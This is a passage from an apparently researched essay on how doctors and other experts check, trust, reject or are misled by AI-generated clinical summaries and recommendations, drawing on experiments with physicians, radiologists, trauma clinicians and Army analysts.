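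A machine can also make a summary and its source appear to agree. When Liu and colleagues added an unsupported diagnosis to a note as a possibility, later summaries sometimes repeated it. A reader who checked such a summary against the note would find that they matched.

### When a check is worth the time

Nobody can check everything, so the practical question is which claims to check. A simple rule is to check when

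chance of a serious error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the time

The doctor can compare the benefit of a check with the time it takes by asking how many minutes she would work to prevent the error. Suppose she is about to treat a clot and, according to the summary, the patient takes no blood thinners. She thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that this is wrong, but if it is, the treatment could make him bleed, and she would work 1,000 minutes to prevent that. Looking at the drug list takes 2 minutes and would reveal the error 90 percent of the time, so the check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18 minutes. The date of his last clinic visit may be five times as likely to be wrong, but if correcting it saves only 10 minutes, an equally quick and reliable check is worth 0.9 minutes, and she should skip it because it takes longer than that.

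Time pressure and a good track record both reduce the number of checks that pass this test. In the table, each check takes 2 minutes, but in a crowded department each minute counts as three because other patients are waiting. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a serious error | Chance the check finds it | Loss avoided (minutes) | Value of the check | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
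| Quiet night, unfamiliar tool | 5% | 80% | 100 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Crowded night, unfamiliar tool | 5% | 80% | 100 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Quiet night, tool with a good record | 1% | 80% | 100 | 0.8 | 2 | No |
| Crowded night, good record, graver error | 1% | 80% | 1,000 | 8 | 6 | Yes |

A doctor who skips the checks in the second and third rows is therefore not being careless. But she may carry the habit over to the last row, where an error would do ten times the harm even though the tool is just as reliable and the department just as busy. Hurrying also makes the check less effective. If she skims the record and has only a 40 percent chance of spotting the mistake, the check in the last row is worth 4 minutes and no longer justifies the time it takes.

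The effort of checking also matters when the sources are hard to use. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. Some checking is slow even for researchers. Liu and colleagues had a clinician review only 24 pairs of summaries, because each pair had to be judged against a full record and they had only one clinician's time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer correcting an AI-written reply to a patient than they would have spent writing it themselves.

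A tool's track record is weaker evidence than it seems if the reader has rarely checked its summaries. Suppose the doctor has used a tool for 100 patients and never found a serious error. If she checked all 100 summaries thoroughly, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3 percent, since a worse tool would pass every check less than one time in twenty. If she checked only 10, the same reasoning rules out only error rates above 26 percent. She can't count the other 90 as error-free, because a summary that left out a swollen calf would still have seemed fine to her.

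*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Ten correct suggestions were weak evidence that later ones would be right, although radiologists would rarely encounter a real product that changed so abruptly.

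The rule also shows why omissions are hard to catch. Like the automatic graders, the doctor has no claim to look up when a fact is missing. She would have to search the record for something she does not know is there, using the frame the summary gave her. The second number in the rule may therefore be close to zero.

### Links back to the record

Attaching the source to each claim can make a summary quicker to check. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested such summaries with eight physicians in Boston. GPT-4o used a heart failure template to extract facts from each patient's notes, then condensed them into a summary. A list at the bottom gave the type and date of each source note. The references were not clickable, so to check a claim, the physicians had to scroll down, read the reference and find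 the note in the hospital's record system.

Each physician answered 19 questions about each of eight patients entering hospital with heart failure, such as whether the patient had had a heart scan in the past six months. They had both the summary and the record for half of the patients, and only the record for the rest. They took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). They answered 86.7 percent of questions correctly with the summary and 88.1 percent without it, also not a significant difference.

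The physicians answered 69.5 percent of the questions from the summary without opening the record to verify it, and were about as accurate on those as when they worked from the record. Physicians who relied on the summary for more of the questions finished faster. That doesn't show that heavier use would speed up everyone, because each physician chose when to rely on the summary and may have done so when it was good.

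The physicians' choices fit the point about omissions. They relied on the summary alone 82.7 percent of the time for past heart procedures, but only 27.6 percent of the time for reasons a patient should not take an ACE inhibitor, a common type of heart drug. A summary can list the procedures a patient has had, but when it mentions no reason to avoid a drug, the reader cannot tell whether there is none or the machine missed it. Verma and colleagues suggest the same explanation. If they are right, the physicians chose sensibly what to check, and used some of the time saved on easy questions to look up the answers to hard ones.

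All eight physicians said they would probably use the summaries in practice, and several singled out the references as valuable. They wanted to hover over a sentence to see its source and who had written it. These cues are similar to the ones the intelligence analysts used. The model also had instructions to point out contradictions between notes. Physicians thought it brought out ambiguity and inconsistency effectively in 62.1 percent of the summaries, the lowest of their ratings.

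Some physicians noticed small inaccuracies and stopped using the summaries. Verma and colleagues think this may partly explain why the summaries saved so little time. They inferred this from the physicians' comments and did not measure how many physicians stopped or how serious the errors were.

### Rejecting bad advice without looking back

A reference helps only if the reader follows it when something seems wrong. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used eye-tracking glasses to see where doctors look at that moment. They put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a member of the team playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician did an examination and chose doses of fluid and of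 a drug that raises blood pressure before seeing an AI's recommendation.

The AI was fictitious. It recommended safe doses for four patients and extreme doses for two, such as a large increase in the blood pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high. The researchers then asked each physician whether they would stop the machine if it were about to give these doses automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92 percent if it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion, since the colleague would most likely have stopped the dose.

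The eye-tracking glasses worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians. These 19 looked at the AI's screen 37 percent more often when the recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe. But they did not look significantly more at the patient, the monitor or the chart, and they paid no more attention to the on-screen explanations. They seem to have rejected the advice without returning to the evidence.

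This was probably less of a problem than it sounds. The physicians had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and had already settled on a dose, so an extreme recommendation clashed with what they knew. Going back to the chart would have taken time and told them little, though they were not under time pressure. The result suggests that doctors can catch a bad recommendation by comparing it with their own reading of the case. A doctor who first learns about the case from a summary has no earlier reading to compare it with, so she would need to go back to the chart, which these physicians did not do.

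They also had the easier task of judging a dose. A reader can see that a dose ten times too high is wrong without checking the source, but a summary that omits the calf is harder to catch because everything it does say is true and ordinary.

### When the machine's output is wrong

When a machine's output is sometimes wrong, people can accept output they should have rejected or checked (overreliance) or discard output that was right (unwarranted rejection). A study that measures only overreliance cannot show whether a doctor uses summaries well, because a doctor who ignored every summary would never overrely on them.

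Most experiments with planted errors measure overreliance. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and put errors into 4 of the drafts. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. A reply is more like a summary than a drug dose is, because it is fluent text with one wrong statement among many correct ones.

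Training does not seem to remove the problem. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

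Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Three of the six cases had no planted errors for either group, so if the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether advice that is wrong in half the cases leaves doctors worse off than no advice.

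A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without seeing it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8 percent of the time if it was hidden.

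Without the hidden suggestions as a baseline, the researchers might have reported that doctors follow wrong advice in more than half of cases. The excess over that baseline was 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.09). On balance the assistant helped. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it, although consultations with it took 10.7 percent longer. The company that makes the assistant took part in the study, and doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably makes the assistant look more helpful than it is.

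### Rejecting output that was right

Two experiments measured both failures. In the intensive care simulation, the physicians also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. The simulation had twice as many safe recommendations as unsafe ones, so the physicians stopped about 63 unsafe ones and 44 safe ones, and let about 13 unsafe ones through. Not all of the 44 were mistakes, because experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis and a physician may reasonably refuse a dose that others would accept. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a pilot in which doctors agreed with the researchers' labels of safe and unsafe 93 percent of the time, so such disagreement could explain some of the 44, but not most of them.

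The other experiment used errors the model made itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description, with no time limit. Some worked without GPT-4. The others saw its diagnosis by itself, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the results for cases where the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong or both right.

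| What the radiologists saw | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | Gave a different diagnosis when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 30.6% | 9.9% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 80.0% | 12.3% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 9.2% |

The list of five did worst on both measures. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes the possibilities look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. Summaries that end with a list of problems, as many do, may have the same effect. But the model made different mistakes in each format, so the 80 percent comes partly from different patients. Nobody measured how often radiologists working alone would have made the same errors.

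The step-by-step reasoning helped most overall, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. In that format the model was right for 80 percent of the patients. Out of every 100 diagnoses, the radiologists would have accepted about 6 that were wrong and rejected between 5 and 7 that were right. The rate of overreliance was three times the rate of rejection, but the two failures left about the same number of patients without a correct answer because the model was right much more often than it was wrong. As machines get more accurate, rejection will account for a larger share of the remaining errors. In this experiment, the model alone did better than any group of radiologists.

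It is harder to say whether the Boston physicians were wrong to give up on their summaries. An error that a reader notices is evidence about the errors she can't see, and how much weight it deserves depends on the results of her earlier checks. Suppose a physician thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good, with errors in 5 percent of its summaries, or poor, with errors in 30 percent. If the first summary she checks contains an error, the probability that the tool is poor rises from 50 to 86 percent. If she finds no errors in the first 20 summaries and one in the twenty-first, that probability is about 1 percent, and she should carry on using the tool.

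The Boston physicians saw about four summaries each, so their quick loss of trust may have been reasonable. It would be less reasonable if the errors were trivial, since a misspelt drug name is poor evidence that the tool misses drug allergies. A physician who stops reading the summaries won't notice if they get better, so a bad first impression can last long after the tool has improved.

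## Noticing that a frame is wrong and replacing it

A doctor who finds an error in a summary can correct it and carry on. A wrong frame is harder to replace because every sentence supporting it may be true. For example, a summary may correctly say that a breathless man has heart failure and stopped taking his tablets. If a blood clot is causing his breathlessness, the emergency doctor has to work that out from something that heart failure doesn't explain.

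In *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025) describe data/frame theory as a loop. A person extracts a set of evidence *E* from the raw information, thinks of hypotheses it suggests, and gives each hypothesis *H* a score *s*(*E*, *H*) between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence. If the best score reaches a threshold *δ*, she stops. If it doesn't, she looks for more evidence, more hypotheses or both, and scores the hypotheses again.

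The loop shows why one omission can prevent a revision. A crude score for a hypothesis is the share of known facts it explains. With *δ* set at 0.9, a doctor who knows all six facts about the breathless man keeps looking, because heart failure explains five of them and scores only 0.83. If the summary leaves out the swollen calf, heart failure explains all five remaining facts and she stops. If the summary leaves out any other fact, heart failure explains four out of five and she keeps looking. Real doctors don't count facts this way, and one striking sign can outweigh several dull ones, but omitting the fact that heart failure doesn't explain would still make the diagnosis look stronger, while omitting one it does explain would not.

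### When an expectation fails

Experts usually start to revise a frame when something they expected doesn't happen. If fluid on the lungs is the problem, an injection that makes the man pass urine should ease his breathing within an hour or so. A summary that put the time of the injection next to "breathing unchanged at 02:30" would make it obvious that the injection hadn't worked, while one that read "heart failure, treated" would record the injection without its result.

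The doctor also has to be paying attention when the odd fact arrives, and an early clue can make her less attentive. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases and told them to work as if in a busy emergency room. Some cases contained a striking but misleading detail, such as a history of prostate cancer in a man who actually had liver cirrhosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' diagnoses scored 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the beginning.

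Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two positions, but only the early detail made students read faster, by about 11 percent per word. They seem to have settled on an answer and skimmed the rest. A summary's opening line is in the same position as that early detail. However, the students got most cases wrong anyway, and they had been told in the instructions that first impressions are often correct. Al Essa and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which such details did not mislead physicians who knew which findings separate similar diseases.

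### Explaining the odd fact away

People who notice that evidence doesn't fit their frame can still explain it away. For their Army project, Sieck and colleagues collected 14 accounts from co-workers who had got lost while driving. They used the phrase "bending the map" to describe how drivers explain away signs that they are in the wrong place.

They then ran two experiments with the same 60 participants on how people handle facts that don't fit. Twenty were members of the public, 23 had almost finished training in information operations, and 17 had worked in that field. Peers had named four of the last group as experts, but several participants, including some of those four, said the field was too new to have experts.

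In the first experiment, 60 participants read about a provincial governor in Afghanistan and described aloud what they thought was going on. The governor supported the government and had no record of running militias or trafficking drugs. But according to official reports, he had met America's adversaries more than once. He had also left town for two or three weeks, and he gave a roundabout answer when a junior officer asked him about it. In the real case behind the scenario, the governor was building relationships between all the groups in his province. Judging from the reported percentages, only three participants considered a similar explanation.

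Experience helped in some ways. Among people with field experience, 77 percent questioned the evidence against the governor, compared with 45 percent of the public, and 53 percent mentioned Afghan culture, compared with 5 percent of the public. Trainees did worse than the public in one respect, as only 17 percent of them considered that the governor might be pro-American, compared with about half of each of the other groups. Trainees were also much more confident than the public at first (69 versus 53 on a 100-point scale) and about as confident as people with field experience (71).

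The American major who lived through the real incident took two months to reach the right explanation. He first thought the governor was naive, then a second report of a meeting pushed him towards thinking the governor was hostile. Intelligence staff had a range of possible reasons for the governor's absence, but operations were moving so fast that hardly anyone considered them. In August the governor more or less told a junior officer from another unit what he was doing, but the major's organisation gave this little weight because of the officer's rank. The major changed his mind only after a senior leader he trusted met the governor and believed him.

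A summary might have saved weeks by putting the possible reasons for the absence next to the governor's explanation. It could also have shortened the explanation to "gave an evasive answer", which would have confirmed the suspicion.

Sometimes a summary leaves out the evidence that conflicts with the reader's frame. In the blinded comparison *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a reviewer noticed that the machine's and the physician's summaries of one patient both reported a clot in a vein that drains the brain. Doctors had initially been concerned about a clot, but the final scan did not show one. A reader of either summary would have had no reason to doubt the clot.

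### Acting on a frame creates evidence for it

A frame also influences what people do, which influences what they see next. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) had 105 physicians decide, one patient at a time, whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians learned each outcome immediately.

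They gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both.

Their own prescribing helps to explain this. At those rates, about 65 percent of the first group would recover and 48 percent of the second, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would see the difference the AI had predicted. To find the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each group. A machine summary of the 60 cases could include that comparison in one line, but it could also report the overall rates of 65 and 48 percent, which would be accurate but support the false labels.

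In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise it. In these experiments they had only a label, a treatment and an outcome, so they lacked most of what experts use to doubt a machine.

### Asking why the buses were empty

The second Army experiment tested whether people pursue an anomaly once they have seen it. Its scenario came from Kosovo, where American soldiers had been escorting a bus that took students from the Serb minority to college. To save money, the Americans cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one, and then to a single guard on the bus. The number of daily riders fell from between 60 and 80 to between 50 and 60, and then to 10. In reality, the students' mothers had forbidden them to go.

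Most participants (73 percent), regardless of experience, saw that the drop in riders was the central problem, but far fewer asked the questions that could have explained it. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Asked why students had stopped riding | Asked whether someone else was deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 20 | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) |
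| Trainees | 23 | 1 (4%) | 2 (9%) |
| Field experience | 13 | 3 (23%) | 3 (23%) |
| Named as experts | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |

The 50 percent for experts is two people. If the last two rows are combined, 5 of the 17 people with field experience asked each question, compared with 3 of the 43 without it. The difference is statistically significant, but the numbers are small. Only three of the 60 suggested that the family was deciding, and people with field experience were no more likely to do so. Those with field experience were again somewhat more confident than the others, though this time the difference could have been due to chance. Confidence tended to rise in both groups after people talked the problem through, although they had learned nothing new.

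The experiment could not show whether asking "why" leads to the answer, because nobody was there to reply. Sieck and colleagues took the idea from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who gave people a false hypothesis and asked them to work out how genes control other genes. Those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who tried to explain the results that contradicted it tended to succeed.

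### Two summaries of the bus problem

In the real incident, the Americans did ask the students, who said they didn't feel secure. The commander sent his people back to ask why. The students then said that they would like to go to college but their mothers wouldn't let them. The Americans had assumed that college students make their own decisions.

Imagine that a machine had summarised the reports for the commander just after the students' first answer. One version might read:

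*Riders have fallen from 60–80 a day to 10 since the armoured escort ended. Students cite lack of security. Drivers plan to strike over the same issue.*

All of this is true, and it forms a complete story. The commander would probably ask next how to make the route safer, or how to convince the students that it already is. He might order more patrols and more of the posters and surveillance videos his staff had already shown them. He might also turn to the drivers, as the Americans did at first.

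A second version keeps one more fact:

*Riders have fallen from 60–80 a day to 10 since the armoured escort ended. Students now cite lack of security. In April they complained about cost and access to the buses, and it was the drivers who worried about security.*

The students' reason has now changed. They may have become frightened when the last vehicle left, or they may be repeating someone else's fear. To find out, the commander has to ask who is worried, which leads to the mothers.

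A summariser with a tight length limit could easily drop the extra sentence and merge the April complaints into "students and drivers raised cost, access and security", and nobody checking that line against the reports would call it false.

The second version makes the right question more likely, but the reader still has to infer a lot himself. Rumours that students would stay away if security was cut had circulated before the change, so he could read their answer as confirmation. The second version also doesn't mention mothers, and the Americans' Serb-born cultural adviser had not thought of them either. The first frame was not entirely wrong, since the mothers' objection was about security. After the Americans visited about 80 homes, daily ridership rose only to between 20 and 30 for the rest of the term.

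### Comparing explanations without drifting

A summary that lists more explanations could help against fixation, but a study of anaesthetists shows that too many explanations can also be a problem. For the doctoral dissertation *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph observed 39 advanced trainees, one at a time, in a simulated operating theatre. The patient, played by a computer-controlled mannequin, was a 29-year-old woman who needed her appendix out. Her oxygen level was slowly falling because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Other causes, such as asthma or a collapsed lung, were plausible, but some evidence contradicted each of them.

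*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) reports how the trainees did. "Drifting" here means jumping from one diagnosis to another without testing any of them properly, which Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonding.

| Behaviour | Doctors | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered (average) | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
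| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Drifting | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

Drifting was more common than fixation. The drifters considered more diagnoses than the doctors who succeeded, but the successful doctors pursued each one further. This difference in thoroughness is partly true by definition, because Rudolph took thorough testing into account when she sorted the doctors into groups. She attributed the failures to limits in reflection and communication, not to weak technical knowledge.

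Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model of a doctor in this situation. She acts on her leading diagnosis, and her actions gradually produce new evidence. The more plausible the diagnosis seems, the less weight she gives to that evidence. Meanwhile a rival diagnosis becomes more plausible, and if it overtakes the leading one, she switches to it and starts testing again. In the runs they describe, the fourth diagnosis was correct.

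When confidence greatly reduced the simulated doctor's attention to evidence, she never left her first diagnosis. When the effect was weak, she reached the correct diagnosis but abandoned it before the confirming results arrived. When it was moderate, she rejected three wrong diagnoses and kept the right one. Working through the tests faster also stopped her from abandoning diagnoses too early. The researchers adjusted the model to reproduce what the trainees had done, so it offers a possible explanation for these patterns but doesn't prove it. The model does suggest that some stubbornness is useful, since a doctor has to hold on to an idea long enough to test it.

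The same summary could therefore help one doctor and harm another. A list of other possible causes might help a fixated doctor reconsider but give a drifting doctor more explanations to jump between. The drifting doctor would benefit more from a record of what she has already ruled out, with a note of any check still to be done, such as "nobody has yet passed a catheter down the tube". A summary that changed its leading explanation every few minutes could even cause a doctor who was close to the answer to start drifting.

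### More possibilities, less detail

An experiment shows that AI help can make a person's view broader but shallower. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) asked 348 people to watch two crowdfunding pitches, list the pros and cons of each, and pick the company that would do better. One company sold a water-filter bottle and later succeeded, while the other sold a device for charging and storage at power sockets and failed. Some participants had only three minutes per company, including the video, and some had a GPT-4o chatbot that worked from a transcript of the pitch.

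The researchers recruited the participants through an online platform. The participants were not professional startup investors, but all had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy, and 243 described themselves as managers or top-level employees.

| | Three minutes, no chatbot | Three minutes, chatbot | No limit, no chatbot | No limit, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of consideration listed | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
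| Points per kind | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Picked the successful company | 54% | 65% | 62% | 66% |

Under the time limit, people with the chatbot covered more kinds of consideration but made fewer points about each. They more often looked beyond the product's appeal to customers and considered matters such as costs and competitors. They also felt more hurried and overloaded, and remembered fewer of the points they had written.

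None of the differences in picking the winner was statistically significant, but the study doesn't rule out a useful improvement. With 105 people in one hurried group and 71 in the other, the chatbot's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 25. The study also tested only one pair of companies.

The amount of detail in each frame matters when someone compares them. A doctor who sees "blood clot" as the seventh item in a list can hardly weigh it against heart failure until she knows which finding would distinguish the two. But the participants in this experiment never had to give up a view that the facts contradicted, so the experiment measured how they built frames and not how they replaced them.

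In design work, reframing means finding a new way to see a problem, such as treating complaints about slow lifts as complaints about boring waits. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs help with this. They studied 280 people with design experience, some of whom worked alone while others used GPT-4o in one of three ways. Expert raters judged the frames produced with the model no more novel or useful than those produced without it. Among people who used the model, those who understood reframing better produced more novel frames, but this gap did not appear among people who worked alone. Reframing a design problem differs from noticing that a frame is wrong, however, because there is no single correct frame to find and no new fact disproves the old one.

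The timing of the help may matter too. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. Students who had help from a language model came up with more options. Their options also had less strategic focus if the help began while they were still defining the problem, but not if it began later. The paper's proposed explanation is that early help creates anchors that limit the later search.

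### Recovering the facts already set aside

A person who replaces a frame also has to reconsider facts she dismissed, as the neonatal nurse did with the limp arm and the undigested food. Someone who dismisses facts one at a time can keep a wrong frame for a long time. Suppose the emergency doctor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of heart failure over a clot, a probability of 90 percent. Over the next two hours she gets three independent findings, each five times as likely with a clot as with heart failure. If she explains each one away as it arrives, she stays at 90 percent, whereas giving all three their full weight would lower the odds to 9 to 125 and the probability of heart failure to about 7 percent.

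A machine could be a great help here because it can bring back a note from two hours ago as easily as one from the last minute. If it works from the original notes, all three findings can reappear together. But if it updates its own previous summary, which left out the first two as minor, only the third remains, and the probability of heart failure falls no further than 64 percent. The doctor would then have to remember the other two or go back to the record.

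### Experts, summaries and changed minds

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether AI summaries help or hinder experts in reframing. Such an experiment would give experts a summary that supports a wrong frame, then present contradicting evidence and measure whether and when they changed their minds. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues come closest. Practising physicians in them saw evidence against a machine's output, but that output was a single label per patient, not an account of the case. *Augmentation or erosion* also notes that none of the studies it found directly tested whether the fluent, assured language of generative models makes people more likely to disregard contradictory information. Zheng and colleagues plan to study dermatologists using a prototype based on their loop, but the prototype works from images of skin, not written summaries.

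A direct test would also need a comparison group of experts who spent the same time reading the original reports. The major in Afghanistan kept a wrong explanation for two months without any machine assistance, so without that comparison, a slow change of mind after reading a summary would be weak evidence that the summary caused the delay.

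## Speed and accuracy when experts are given summaries

A good summary could help an expert reach the same decision sooner or make a better decision in the same time. A study that measures only one of these effects can mislead, since a doctor who finishes in half the time may have skipped something important. The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues measured both speed and accuracy, with clinicians who had about two minutes per case. It tested an information synthesis with and without added recommendations.

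### Two minutes to treat an injured child

The researchers recruited 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems, all trained to treat severe injuries. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Twenty-two were residents or fellows, who were still becoming experts.

Each clinician worked through 12 cases based on injured children treated at a Washington hospital. In a video, a voice gave the paramedics' report and then the examination findings, while a monitor showed the vital signs. After about a minute and a half of this, clinicians had 30 seconds on a countdown clock to finish saying whether the child needed each of five urgent treatments. The researchers scored the answers for two of these, a blood transfusion and a neurosurgical procedure.

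For three cases, participants had only the video. For another three, they also had a display that collected the main findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. For the other six, the display added a risk estimate and a recommendation about each of the two treatments after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and they made 3 of the 12 recommendations wrong. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not how often.

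To make the cases hard, the researchers picked children whose risk of needing one of the two treatments was borderline, according to a statistical model. One participant had trouble playing the videos, which left 34 people and 816 decisions. Without support, participants made the right decision about 56 percent of the time, not much better than chance.

Mastrianni and colleagues report the effects of the displays as odds ratios. The odds of being right are the number of right decisions divided by the number of wrong ones, so 56 percent right means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 2 means the odds doubled, but not that people were right twice as often. Doubling odds of 1.27 gives 2.55, which is 72 percent right.

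The last column of the table converts the ratios into percentages, which are approximate because the researchers' statistical model also adjusted for things such as the difficulty of the decision and the clinician's specialty.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Share of decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | From 56% to 62% (interval 50% to 72%) |
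| Synthesis with recommendations against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | From 56% to 70% (interval 61% to 77%) |
| Synthesis with recommendations against synthesis alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | From 62% to 70% (interval 61% to 77%) |

The synthesis alone made no statistically significant difference, but it may still have had an effect. The interval runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16, and either would matter to a hospital. With about 200 decisions in each of these two conditions, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the synthesis raised the share of correct decisions from 56 percent to about 71 percent.

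Recommendations did make a significant difference compared with no support, but not compared with the synthesis alone. The interval for the second comparison includes both no difference and a doubling of the odds, so these results don't establish that only recommendations help. Participants also made twice as many decisions with recommendations as with the synthesis alone, which made a benefit from recommendations easier to detect.

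### When the clinicians made up their minds

Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing any examination findings, when they knew little more than how the injury had happened, what the paramedics had reported and the first vital signs in the hospital. They changed their answer in 89 of the 816 decisions (11 percent) and ran out of time in 8. Neither display significantly affected how long they took to give a first or a final answer.

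Answering on so few cues fits the recognition-primed model. But Klein's fire commanders could watch the building and change their plans, while these participants could only listen to the rest of the report, and they seldom changed their minds.

| Support | Right when the final answer came before the report ended | Right when it came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Synthesis | 55% | 65% |
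| Synthesis with recommendations | 64% | 68% |

With the synthesis, later answers were right more often. The findings stayed on the screen after the voice had stopped, and some participants said they used them to spot abnormalities and check their logic, so the display may have helped people who went back over the case. However, Mastrianni and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to wait. Participants who answered late may have been more careful, or may have waited in cases where the last findings made the answer clear. Later answers were no more accurate without the display, which is slight evidence against those explanations, but the researchers did not test whether the ten-point difference could be due to chance.

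The last row is harder to explain. Until the report ended, participants in the recommendation condition saw the same kind of display as they did with the synthesis alone, yet the answers they had settled on by then were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent with the synthesis alone. The published counts imply that recommendations did not change about 328 of the 408 decisions in this condition, because the participant had either moved on to the next case before one appeared or kept an earlier answer.

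Part of the gap comes from how the answers were sorted. When a participant corrected a wrong answer after seeing a recommendation, the wrong answer was no longer counted among the early answers, which raised the measured accuracy of the rest. But participants made only 15 such corrections after a correct recommendation, and counting them as early mistakes would lower the 64 percent only to about 62. The rest of the gap may be chance, or people may have listened harder when they expected a second opinion.

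The researchers found no significant difference between how much correct and wrong recommendations helped. If the recommendations had worked mainly by giving people the answer, correct ones should have helped more. Some participants said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think, which could help even when the recommendation is wrong. Still, the experiment is weaker evidence for recommendations than the odds ratio of 1.80 suggests.

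The researchers also put no deliberate errors in the synthesis, so the results can't show what happens when a summary omits a swollen calf or reports a finding that isn't there. Participants heard the case while the display filled up, so they could compare the two. The display also condensed only ninety seconds of speech, rather than hundreds of pages of records.

### Eighteen seconds a visit

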